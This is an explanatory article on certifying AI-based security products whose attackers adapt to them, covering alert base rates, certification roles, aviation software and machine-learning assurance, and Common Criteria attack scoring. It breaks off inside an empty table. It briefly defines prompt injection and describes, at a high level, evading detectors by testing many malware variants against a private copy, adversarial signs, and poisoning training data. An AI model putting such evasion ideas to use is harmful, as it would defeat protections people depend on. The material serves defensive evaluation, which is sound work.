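# Certification of AI-based security products whose adversaries adapt to the tool

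## What AI security products do and what a certificate claims

An AI security product is software that uses machine learning to detect, block or respond to attacks, either in computer networks or at physical checkpoints such as airport security lanes. A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a named product met stated requirements when the body evaluated it. Certificates are common where buyers cannot easily judge quality themselves, and airliners and medical devices both need them. Unlike most other certified goods, security products face people who want them to fail. An adaptive attacker can buy the product or probe it from outside, learn how it behaves, and change the attack to get past it. Under those conditions, a certificate's value to a buyer depends on what the product does and exactly what the certificate covers.

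### Six kinds of product

Malware and endpoint detectors run on the devices they protect, such as laptops and servers, which are called endpoints. They take in files and a running record of which files each program opens, which other programs it starts, and which addresses it contacts. They output a verdict or a score. The software quarantines the file immediately in clear cases and alerts a person in doubtful ones.

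Network intrusion detection systems monitor traffic between machines and output alerts. In larger organisations, these go to a security operations centre, a team that monitors the whole network. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts sort the alerts, a second tier investigates incidents, and a third hunts for intruders and does the forensic work. Additional software now filters, ranks and groups the alerts before analysts see them. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's summary of a poll by the training organisation SANS, 79% of these centres use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

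At an airport, X-ray screening software analyses the scanner's image of a bag and raises an alarm if it detects a suspicious object, often drawing a box around it. A screening officer then looks at the image and decides whether to open the bag. Biometric spoof detection works alongside face or fingerprint recognition. It uses the camera image or sensor reading to judge whether a live person is present or a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone finger. Usually nobody reviews that judgement, and the phone or gate stays locked if the software detects a fake.

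Prompt injection filters protect applications that run on large language models, such as chat assistants. Prompt injection is text, perhaps hidden in an email or a web page, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The filter scores text before it reaches the model, and the application uses the score to block or pass the text without human review.

Response agents take in alerts and logs and then act, for example by cutting a laptop off from the network or disabling an account. Some only propose the action and wait for an analyst to approve it. CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security vendor, says in a press release that the agents in its Charlotte AI product work under "bounded autonomy", with the customer's security team defining when automated actions occur.

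A person who reviews the software's output before acting on it can catch its mistakes, unless they have come to rely on it too much. A spoof detector or a prompt filter acts without that review, so its errors take effect immediately.

### Error rates and the threshold

Nearly all of these products assign each input a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the product flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

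Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless activity. If the product flags everything, its detection and false alarm rates are both 100%, and if it flags nothing, both are zero. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) plots detection rate against false alarm rate between these extremes as a receiver operating characteristic curve. A better detector has a better curve, but changing the threshold only moves a detector along its own curve. Because a vendor can reach almost any detection rate by choosing the threshold, the figure means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

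Hand-written detection rules involve the same trade-off. Practitioners believe that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour widen coverage, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network intrusion rules, found that such rules significantly increased analysts' workload. The right balance depends on how much a missed attack costs the buyer compared with a wasted investigation, and the two rarely cost the same. A test result holds only for the threshold the laboratory used, so a customer who changes the threshold will get different error rates from those measured.

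### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that a company's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate. Both figures sound excellent. The detector flags 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless events, which is about 10,000. The share of alerts that point to a real attack is

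$$\frac{100 \times 0.99}{100 \times 0.99 + 9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001} = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999.9} \approx 0.0098$$

or just under 1%. An analyst who opens an alert will find nothing about 99 times in 100. The table sets that case between two other thresholds on the same network, with invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
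|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | about 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The bottom row catches about one more attack a day than the middle row but produces 90,000 more false alerts. This is because the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is so low. Harmless events far outnumber attacks, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such figures by intuition, which is the fallacy Axelsson's title refers to.

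Axelsson's example was a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion record, a third of its alarms would be false at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve the lower rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He also expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

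Measurements from practice look worse than the worked example. Ndichu and colleagues cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study of one large operations centre by Yang, Chen and colleagues, in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts traced back to true attacks. As the categories in that title suggest, the rest were not all mistakes by the detector. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* and concluded that most so-called false positives are benign triggers, meaning that the alarm is correct about what happened but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. A typical case would be an administrator scanning the company's own network. No laboratory can know which behaviour is legitimate at a particular customer's site, so a false alarm rate measured on a test bench may not hold there.

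Staff time is limited as well. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37% of them, or about 1,600 a day. A company that sells AI tools for this problem paid for the survey. A team that picked 1,600 of the worked example's 10,099 alerts at random would open about 16 of the 99 true ones. Real teams rank their alerts first and should do better, but the 99% figure describes only the detector, and the company's actual protection could be much weaker.

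### Who does what in certification

Certification involves several organisations. A standard-setter writes the requirements, and a laboratory tests the product against them. A certification body reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditor checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, and often does the same for the laboratory. The buyer relies on the certificate and may have required it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) only sets standards. It does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them.

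ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) defines certification as attestation by a third party, someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. If the vendor vouches for its own product, the correct word is "declaration". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so a certificate covers only what was written down. If the requirements contain no detection rate, the certificate is not evidence about detection. Each certificate also has a scope, the range of things it applies to, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. Under the same standard, the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee.

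Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a real example of this chain, and holds a certificate for the way it manages AI. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name the certification body as Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits. That board belonged to the International Accreditation Forum, which closed on 1 January 2026 and passed its functions to a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation. Amazon says its customers do not become certified by association.

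The vendor usually pays in such a chain, which worries critics. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts on Common Criteria, the main international standard for the security of IT products, and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory, and critics in the literature they reviewed argue that vendors may pick one that is cheaper, faster or less thorough. Common Criteria does have overseers whose job is to keep the laboratories consistent.

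### Products, companies and people

A certificate can apply to a product, a company's way of working, or a person, and press coverage often confuses these. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. An auditor who certifies a company against it examines the organisation rather than its products.

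In January 2026 CrowdStrike announced that it had gained this certificate, which it said "spans" its endpoint detector and its Charlotte AI agents. According to the announcement, the auditors assessed governance, policies, risk management and development practices. The list does not include measuring how many attacks the products catch. Six days later, *CrowdStrike achieves ISO certification for AI security* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reported that the company had won the certificate "for its CrowdStrike Falcon platform". A buyer who read only that headline could easily suppose that someone had tested the detector.

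A management-system certificate is still indirect evidence about a product, because a company that keeps track of its models and records its changes is probably more likely to notice when one of them degrades. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction between the standard, which concerns organisational practices, and the EU's AI Act, which concerns individual AI systems and their safety as products. Certifiers also follow different standards, with ISO/IEC 42006 (IEC, 2025) applying to bodies that audit AI management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products.

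Personal certificates attest that an individual has certain skills. They may soon matter more in Britain, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to build a market of independent firms that check AI systems. The government considered certifying the people who do the checking, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with the people, according to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A certified professional could therefore assess a product that has no certificate.

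### A secure product and an effective one

Even when the certificate does belong to the product, "certified" can mean two things. One is that the product is hard to attack: its updates carry valid signatures, its administrator page needs a proper login, and its code has no known flaw that would let an intruder take it over. This matters a great deal for a malware detector, because an intruder who took it over would gain its deep access to the machine. The other is that the product catches attacks. A detector with flawless code could still miss half of all malware. Common Criteria evaluations mainly address the security of the product, and laboratory detection tests address its effectiveness. Axelsson listed effectiveness and security as separate questions about intrusion detection, and he put attempts to circumvent the detector under security.

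Circumvention fits neither heading well. An attacker who rewrites a piece of malware until its score falls below the threshold has not broken a password or exploited a bug, and the software runs exactly as its developers designed it. Examiners may find no flaws in the code, and the tool may do well in a detection test on last month's malware, even though the rewritten file still gets past it.

The difficulty is that in a deliberate attack, a person chooses the failure. Accidents, by contrast, are harm that nobody intended, as when an administrator switches off a detector by mistake. Random failures happen by chance, as when a disk dies, and engineers can estimate their frequency from past records. Ferreira and colleagues recount that safety standards were inspired by hardware and often tied levels of assurance to statistical failure rates, whereas security standards grew out of the problem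 of many users sharing one computer. A failure rate means much less when someone is choosing the failures. Suppose a detector misses 1% of malware. If chance decided which files got through, the detector would keep stopping 99 attacks in 100. But an attacker with a copy of the product can test variants in private. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing (a crude assumption), 300 variants give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and the attacker can then use that file against every customer with the same version and settings.

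A certificate describes how one version of a product performed against the attacks that the evaluators had at hand. After the evaluation, attackers study the product and adapt to it. The threat population, meaning the kinds of attacks the product meets in use and their proportions, also shifts as criminals take up new methods and drop old ones, even when nobody has singled out this product. The vendor also ships updates, including retrained detection models, so customers may no longer be running the software that the laboratory tested.

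## How aviation certifies software, and how it is extending this to machine learning

Aviation has the best-known system for certifying software, but its methods developed where adversaries adapting to the software were much less of a concern. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Committees of manufacturers, researchers and officials write the technical standards. RTCA and SAE International host these committees in the United States and EUROCAE hosts them in Europe, often jointly, so one standard can carry two numbers. For example, the aircraft software standard is DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both authorities accept this standard as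 the definitive way to show that airborne software complies with their rules.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

The work starts before anyone writes code. Engineers follow the SAE documents ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on safety assessment methods. For example, thrust reversers, which turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow an airliner after landing, must stay shut in the air.

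In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped, worked wrongly or started at the wrong moment. If a thrust reverser fails to open on the runway, the aircraft takes longer to stop, but if it opens in flight, the pilots may lose control. Engineers therefore class opening in flight as catastrophic, the worst of five classes. Under the rules for large airliners, no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, and the average probability of such an effect must be no more than about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour.

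The engineers then assess the proposed design on paper. They draw a fault tree, which starts from the unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose a reverser opens only when two separate control channels both command it, and each channel gives a false command once in 100,000 hours. Both will do so in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, since $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$. This multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, so the engineers look for common causes that could make both fail at once, such as a shared power supply or a burst tyre that cuts both cables. After the equipment is built, they repeat the assessment with real data.

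A programming error is also a common cause of failure if both channels run the same code, because an input that triggers the error makes every copy fail. Software doesn't wear out, and there are no failure records from which to estimate the probability of such an error. ARP4754B deals with these errors by giving each function, and then each piece of hardware or software behind it, a development assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect an error could have. Where two channels are independent, the developer may build both to level B instead of A, or one to A and the other to C.

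### What a developer has to do under DO-178C

The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply. An objective is a result the developer must support with evidence, such as the code matching its design. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author does the checking.

| Worst effect of an error | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives | With independence | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
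|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 | 30 | Each condition shown to affect the outcome |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 | 18 | Each decision taken both ways |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 | 5 | Each statement executed |
| Minor | $10^{-3}$, as a guide | D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| None | None | E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The developer first agrees a plan with the authority, then writes high-level requirements, such as "command the reverser to open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever". Designers refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. At every step the developer records which requirement led to which code and which test, so that reviewers can trace the links in both directions. A requirement that leads to no code means a function is missing, and code that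 leads back to no requirement may do something nobody asked for.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as a sensor value outside its range. They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. For the reverser command, one test with the wheels down and the lever pulled executes the statement, which is enough at level C. Level B needs another test in which the two conditions are not both met. At level A the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: both conditions true, only the wheels down, and only the lever pulled. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

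Throughout the project, the developer controls versions so that everyone knows which code the evidence describes, and quality staff check that the team followed its plan. The authority or its delegates audit the records and can refuse approval.

### Why careful development stands in for measured reliability

None of those 71 objectives asks the developer to measure how often the software fails. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

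$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an hour of operation counts as one trial, a developer needs about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) without a failure to support a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. A thousand test aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the code would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

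Authorities therefore accept evidence of how rigorously the developer worked. Errors enter software at known steps, when someone misreads a requirement or mistypes a condition, and each of those steps has its own check. This evidence is weaker than a measurement, because no one can derive a failure rate from level A, and under DO-178C engineers may not use the levels as failure rates in a safety calculation. The practice rests on engineering judgement and on a long record in which coding errors have caused very few airliner accidents.

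The same formula applies to a malware detector only if the test files are independent random draws from the malicious files that the product will meet in use. Under that assumption, if a laboratory runs 30,000 malicious files through the product, which it could do in a day, and the product misses none, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is $3/30{,}000 = 10^{-4}$, or one file in 10,000. But malware comes in families of closely related files. If the 30,000 files came from 50 families, and the detector either recognised a whole family or missed all of it, the laboratory effectively ran only 50 trials and the bound is about 6%. A random sample of existing malware also cannot represent what an adaptive attacker will write next month.

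Aircraft software cannot be tested for the required number of hours, whereas a malware detector can easily be tested on enough files. But the sampling assumption, which is reasonable for aircraft software, is the weak point for the detector.

### Why neural networks do not fit DO-178C

The developer of a neural network that reads runway signs from camera images can write the high-level requirement, which is to read the sign correctly, but cannot write low-level requirements that define the letter B in terms of pixels. Training replaces that step by adjusting a large set of numbers, the network's weights, until its answers match the labelled examples. No reviewer can trace a requirement to a particular weight.

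Coverage testing also stops being useful for neural networks. Conventional software contains many branches, and measuring coverage shows which ones the tests missed. A neural network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. They add that developers train networks on powerful machines with tools unsuited to an aircraft, and that moving a trained network to a small onboard computer can subtly change its behaviour.

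Engineers have nevertheless brought simple networks through the existing process. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work that showed compatibility up to level C for selected uses, including classifying runway signs. They conclude that the standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach to machine learning is learning assurance, which it set out in detail in a concept paper in March 2024. It defines this as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on data it was not trained on) and be robust (cope with disturbances).

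Much of this depends on the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the machine-learning component is approved to work. For the sign reader, it might cover taxiing below 30 knots, by day or night, in rain but not snow, with visibility above 500 metres. The developer derives the data requirements from this description. If the domain includes wet nights, the training and test sets must both include a reasonable number of correctly labelled images of wet nights. A developer who has no such images has to collect some or remove wet nights from the domain.

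Defining the domain is difficult because it requires knowing in advance which conditions affect the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for doing this because developers had no further guidance.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm climbs back up through tests of ever larger parts. EASA adds a second V for the learning, and the result looks like a W. The developer:

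1. writes the requirements for the component and defines its operational design domain;
2. collects, labels and checks the data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets;
3. trains the model and verifies it on test data that played no part in training;
4. converts the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft and shows that the conversion has not degraded it;
5. verifies the finished component against its requirements and hands it over to the normal system tests.

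The developer must keep records that link each version of the model to its raw data and training run. EASA's objectives also include a quantifiable generalisation bound, a limit on how badly the model may perform on new data. The $3/n$ rule is a simple example. Such a bound depends on test data that represent use, so the operational design domain must describe the conditions of use accurately.

EASA restricts where applicants may use the method. In the 2024 paper, it said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, only in components that contain nothing at level A or B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. A developer could not lower the level of a machine-learning item by pairing it with an independent backup, although developers can do this in conventional designs.

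The difficulty at the higher levels is that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour over a very large range of inputs. Christensen and colleagues studied one way around this for simplified versions of a future collision avoidance system. The original system looks up its advice to pilots in a large table. Even a heavily reduced horizontal table needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of the table in far less space but gets some entries wrong. The researchers checked the network against every entry and stored the correct values for those it got wrong in a small correction table, which the software consults first. Their preferred networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries.

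The combined system then matches the original table at every grid point, though the check does not cover the values between them. This works only because the right answer for every entry existed before anyone trained the network. Nobody has an equivalent table for a malware detector, listing every possible file with its correct verdict.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Europe has proposed rules, but they are not yet in force. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA presents the notice as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and intends it as a general framework that can later serve other parts of aviation. The consultation period was three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First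 Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the regulations of each field. When EASA (2026) described its recent work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed the first notice, still as a proposal, but not the second.

In June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with little or no human involvement. In the meantime, applicants can seek approval under special conditions based on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

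The FAA has started with individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Applicants should use existing processes where these work and begin with low-criticality functions. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and its first approvals cover only learned AI.

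Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed, in what the FAA calls an issue paper, on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. This is a precedent for a modest advisory tool, but it does not address the hard questions about levels A and B.

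The standard meant to unite the two approaches is late. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025 until mid-September. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation the committee gave to the FAA that August, set a publication target of June 2026. When June came, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

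The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a further objection from the FAA, which thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the trained model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operational design domain.

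The authority makes this demand even though it also accepts DO-178C, which relies heavily on process. Measurement is much more practical at the lower levels. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a developer could run on a bank of simulators. Reviewers also need measurements more when they cannot read the reasoning in the code.

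Even when these documents are final, there will be gaps in the guidance for what happens after approval. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, found that practical advice for systems in service was still vague or left to developers and operators.

### How aviation handles deliberate interference

Everything described so far concerns accidents and mistakes, but aviation has a separate process for attacks. DO-326A sets out the steps and DO-356A describes the methods. Their European equivalents are ED-202A and ED-203A. EUROCAE calls the threat "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interaction", which includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks such as radio jamming.

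The engineers first decide which parts of the aircraft need protection and where an outsider could reach them, for instance through a maintenance laptop, a wireless link or the passenger entertainment network. They work out what an intruder could cause and rate the result on the same scale as an accidental failure. They then trace possible routes from the intruder to that result and judge how difficult each would be, given the defences in the way. The worse the result, the harder the attack has to be. If a route is too easy, the designers add a barrier and assess it again.

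The security assessment uses the difficulty of an attack instead of its probability, because nobody can look up how often a determined person will try. The developer must also build the defences to a security assurance level that rises with the severity of the threat. Testers then try to break in using known kinds of intrusion and malformed data.

For conventional equipment, the safety and security processes complement each other, but machine learning leaves a gap between them. Suppose someone alters a runway sign so the network misreads it while a human still reads it correctly. As with rewritten malware, nothing has malfunctioned, and the attacker has had no electronic contact with the aircraft. A safety engineer who tests the network on rain and glare may never try such a sign, and a security engineer may find every interface secure.

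In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association, the main trade body of the American aerospace industry, published *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*. In it, a committee with members from Boeing, GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman complained that the standards work on machine learning dealt with unintentional errors but not intentional ones. The committee accepted that DO-326A and DO-356A could help protect the software on board. But it argued that existing standards did not cover attackers who corrupt the training data, extract a model to study it, or create conditions in which the system bypasses the model. It wanted the first edition of ARP6983 to include protections against such attacks. Without these protections, an applicant might be unable to show that a system was secure, and the authority could then not approve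 it.

The committee behind ARP6983 has since taken up the subject, at least in part. EUROCAE's page for the group lists a draft report on information security concerns in the development of AI-based systems, targeted, like the standard, for the end of 2026. This is less than the association wanted, since applicants cannot demonstrate compliance with a report as they can with a standard. When Bezzecchi and colleagues described the draft standard, they listed processes for safety, data, model design, validation, verification and implementation, but none specifically for security. EASA's concept paper goes further by including a security assessment in the analysis that every AI application must undergo, and EASA acknowledges that existing security practice needs additional guidance for AI.

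Tests based on these ideas can still leave out attackers. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring scheme for level D systems and applies it to software that tells military from civilian vehicles in images from a surveillance aircraft. The tests covered partly hidden vehicles, motion blur and image noise but explicitly excluded adversarial scenarios, even though military crews have good reason to disguise their vehicles.

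### The aviation argument in five premises

The argument behind the aviation standards has five premises, although the standards do not set it out in one place. If all five hold, evidence gathered before approval is a good guide to what will happen afterwards.

1. **Required behaviour can be written down and checked.** Most aircraft functions are narrow, and physics determines what they should do. Engineers can state when a reverser may open, and an inspector can compare the software with that statement. Perception by neural network strains this premise, which is one reason why the authorities keep machine learning away from levels A and B for now.

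2. **No opponent selects the failures.** Ice, lightning and worn bearings do not search for the one input that the testers missed. People do attack aircraft, but airport security and the DO-326A process keep most of them away from the equipment. The premise has exceptions even so. Crews flying near conflict zones now regularly meet false satellite navigation signals that someone is transmitting on purpose.

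3. **Test conditions represent use.** Air behaves in the same way in a test flight as in service. Manufacturers test equipment against standard ranges of temperature, vibration and humidity, and airlines must operate the aircraft within approved limits. Where the engineers misjudged the conditions, compulsory reporting of incidents gives them a chance to find out.

4. **The product in service is the one approved.** Each piece of equipment has a part number and a maintenance record, and a manufacturer needs approval before it changes the design. Software updates are infrequent by the standards of an office computer. The FAA's preference for models that stay fixed after training preserves this arrangement.

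5. **Operators catch a known share of errors.** Pilots hold licences, rehearse emergencies in simulators and can compare one instrument with another. The hazard assessment takes credit for this, so a failure that a crew can readily handle gets a milder class and often a lower assurance level. "Known" is generous, though, because engineers often assume the crew's response without measuring it. Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would quickly recognise and counter a wrong command to the aircraft's stabiliser. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the crews were unable to regain control, and 346 people died.

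## Certifying that the product itself is secure

The first of the five premises, that someone can write down the required behaviour and check it, holds fairly well for a product's own defences. For example, a requirement can be that the administrator page locks after five wrong passwords, and a tester can check this by entering five wrong passwords. Common Criteria, formally ISO/IEC 15408, consists largely of requirements like this, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. As an invented example of a product to certify, version 7.2 of a malware detector for office laptops has deep access to each machine and receives its settings and new detection models from a central server.

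### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces and the security functions it provides. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of why evaluations fail, stresses that the laboratory examines only what this document contains. The vendor also draws a boundary around the part of the product that it wants the laboratory to evaluate. For the detector, the boundary might include the program on the laptop but not the central server, which the evaluators would then assume is secure.

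Vendors rarely write their security requirements from scratch. A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one category of product, such as network devices. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, requires a security target to match its profile exactly. Elsewhere, many vendors still choose an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, where each higher level involves a deeper examination.

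The detector's security target might state that:

- only an administrator can change its settings or switch it off;
- it encrypts its connection to the server with certain named algorithms;
- it installs an update only if the update carries the vendor's valid signature;
- it logs every change of settings.

A laboratory can check all four. The evaluators first install the product by following the vendor's manual, since customers will have to configure it the same way. They then run functional tests, many of which try to provoke a refusal. To test the update requirement, an evaluator changes one byte in a signed update and sends it to the detector, which should reject it. The evaluator also confirms that the detector rejected the update because of its signature, since a full disk could also cause a rejection.

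In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators look for ways around the security functions. They search public sources for known flaws in the product and its components, work out which might apply, and try to exploit those. The standard has five levels of this analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the higher levels, the evaluators also search the design methodically for unpublished flaws.

The laboratory sends a confidential report to the national scheme, which reviews the work, issues the certificate, and publishes the security target with a certification report. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers only version 7.2 in the configuration that the laboratory tested, so it does not apply to version 7.3 or to a laptop on which the customer has chosen other settings.

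### Scoring an attack

Evaluators with unlimited time and money could break into almost anything, so the analysis needs a limit. Common Criteria sets this limit using attack potential, a score for the effort an attack takes. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calculates the score by adding up points for five factors.

Suppose an expert in operating systems buys a copy of the detector and, after six weeks of work, finds a way for an ordinary user to switch it off. Using the method on a target laptop takes an hour and needs only free software.

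| Factor | Range of points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Six weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Public documents | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (a month or more) | Less than a day | 1 |
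| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) | Ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | | 14 |

The total determines which levels of vulnerability analysis the product can still pass if the attack works.

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
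| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

At 14 points, this attack would make the detector fail at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. At AVA_VAN.3 or below, the vendor could still get the certificate without fixing the weakness, and evaluators at the lower levels might not look for it. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, notes that an AVA_VAN.2 assessment would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or higher. Patel says evaluations against NIAP's profiles assume an attacker of only Basic potential, and he advises vendors that face stronger attackers to buy deeper testing separately.

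Scores can also fall after the evaluation. If the expert publishes the method as a script, a layman can use it within a day, and the total drops from 14 to 1. The detector would then fail at every level, even though its code is the same. AI tools that shorten the search would also lower the score.

The method works best when evaluators can count an attacker's options. The Common Criteria methodology gives the example of a PIN of at least four digits, all different. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such four-digit PINs, and the system forbids 14 that run straight up or down, like 4567, leaving 5,026. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, and the terminal allows 60 an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. The evaluators can therefore say with some confidence that a layman could get in within days.

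Most attacks do not allow such a calculation, and the points then depend on the evaluators' judgement. The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides guidance of this sort for one type of equipment. It treats the number of devices an attacker can obtain as a separate factor from the time available to attack them. A guide for malware detectors would have to specify how many points to give for thousands of automated attempts against a private copy.

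### How evaluations go wrong

Patel evaluated network and server products at a commercial laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and his study combines what he learned there with the standards, published evaluation documents and earlier research. He included a type of failure only if it recurs across vendors, it appears at an identifiable step of the evaluation, and a vendor could have prevented it. These criteria produced nine classes of failure.

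| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
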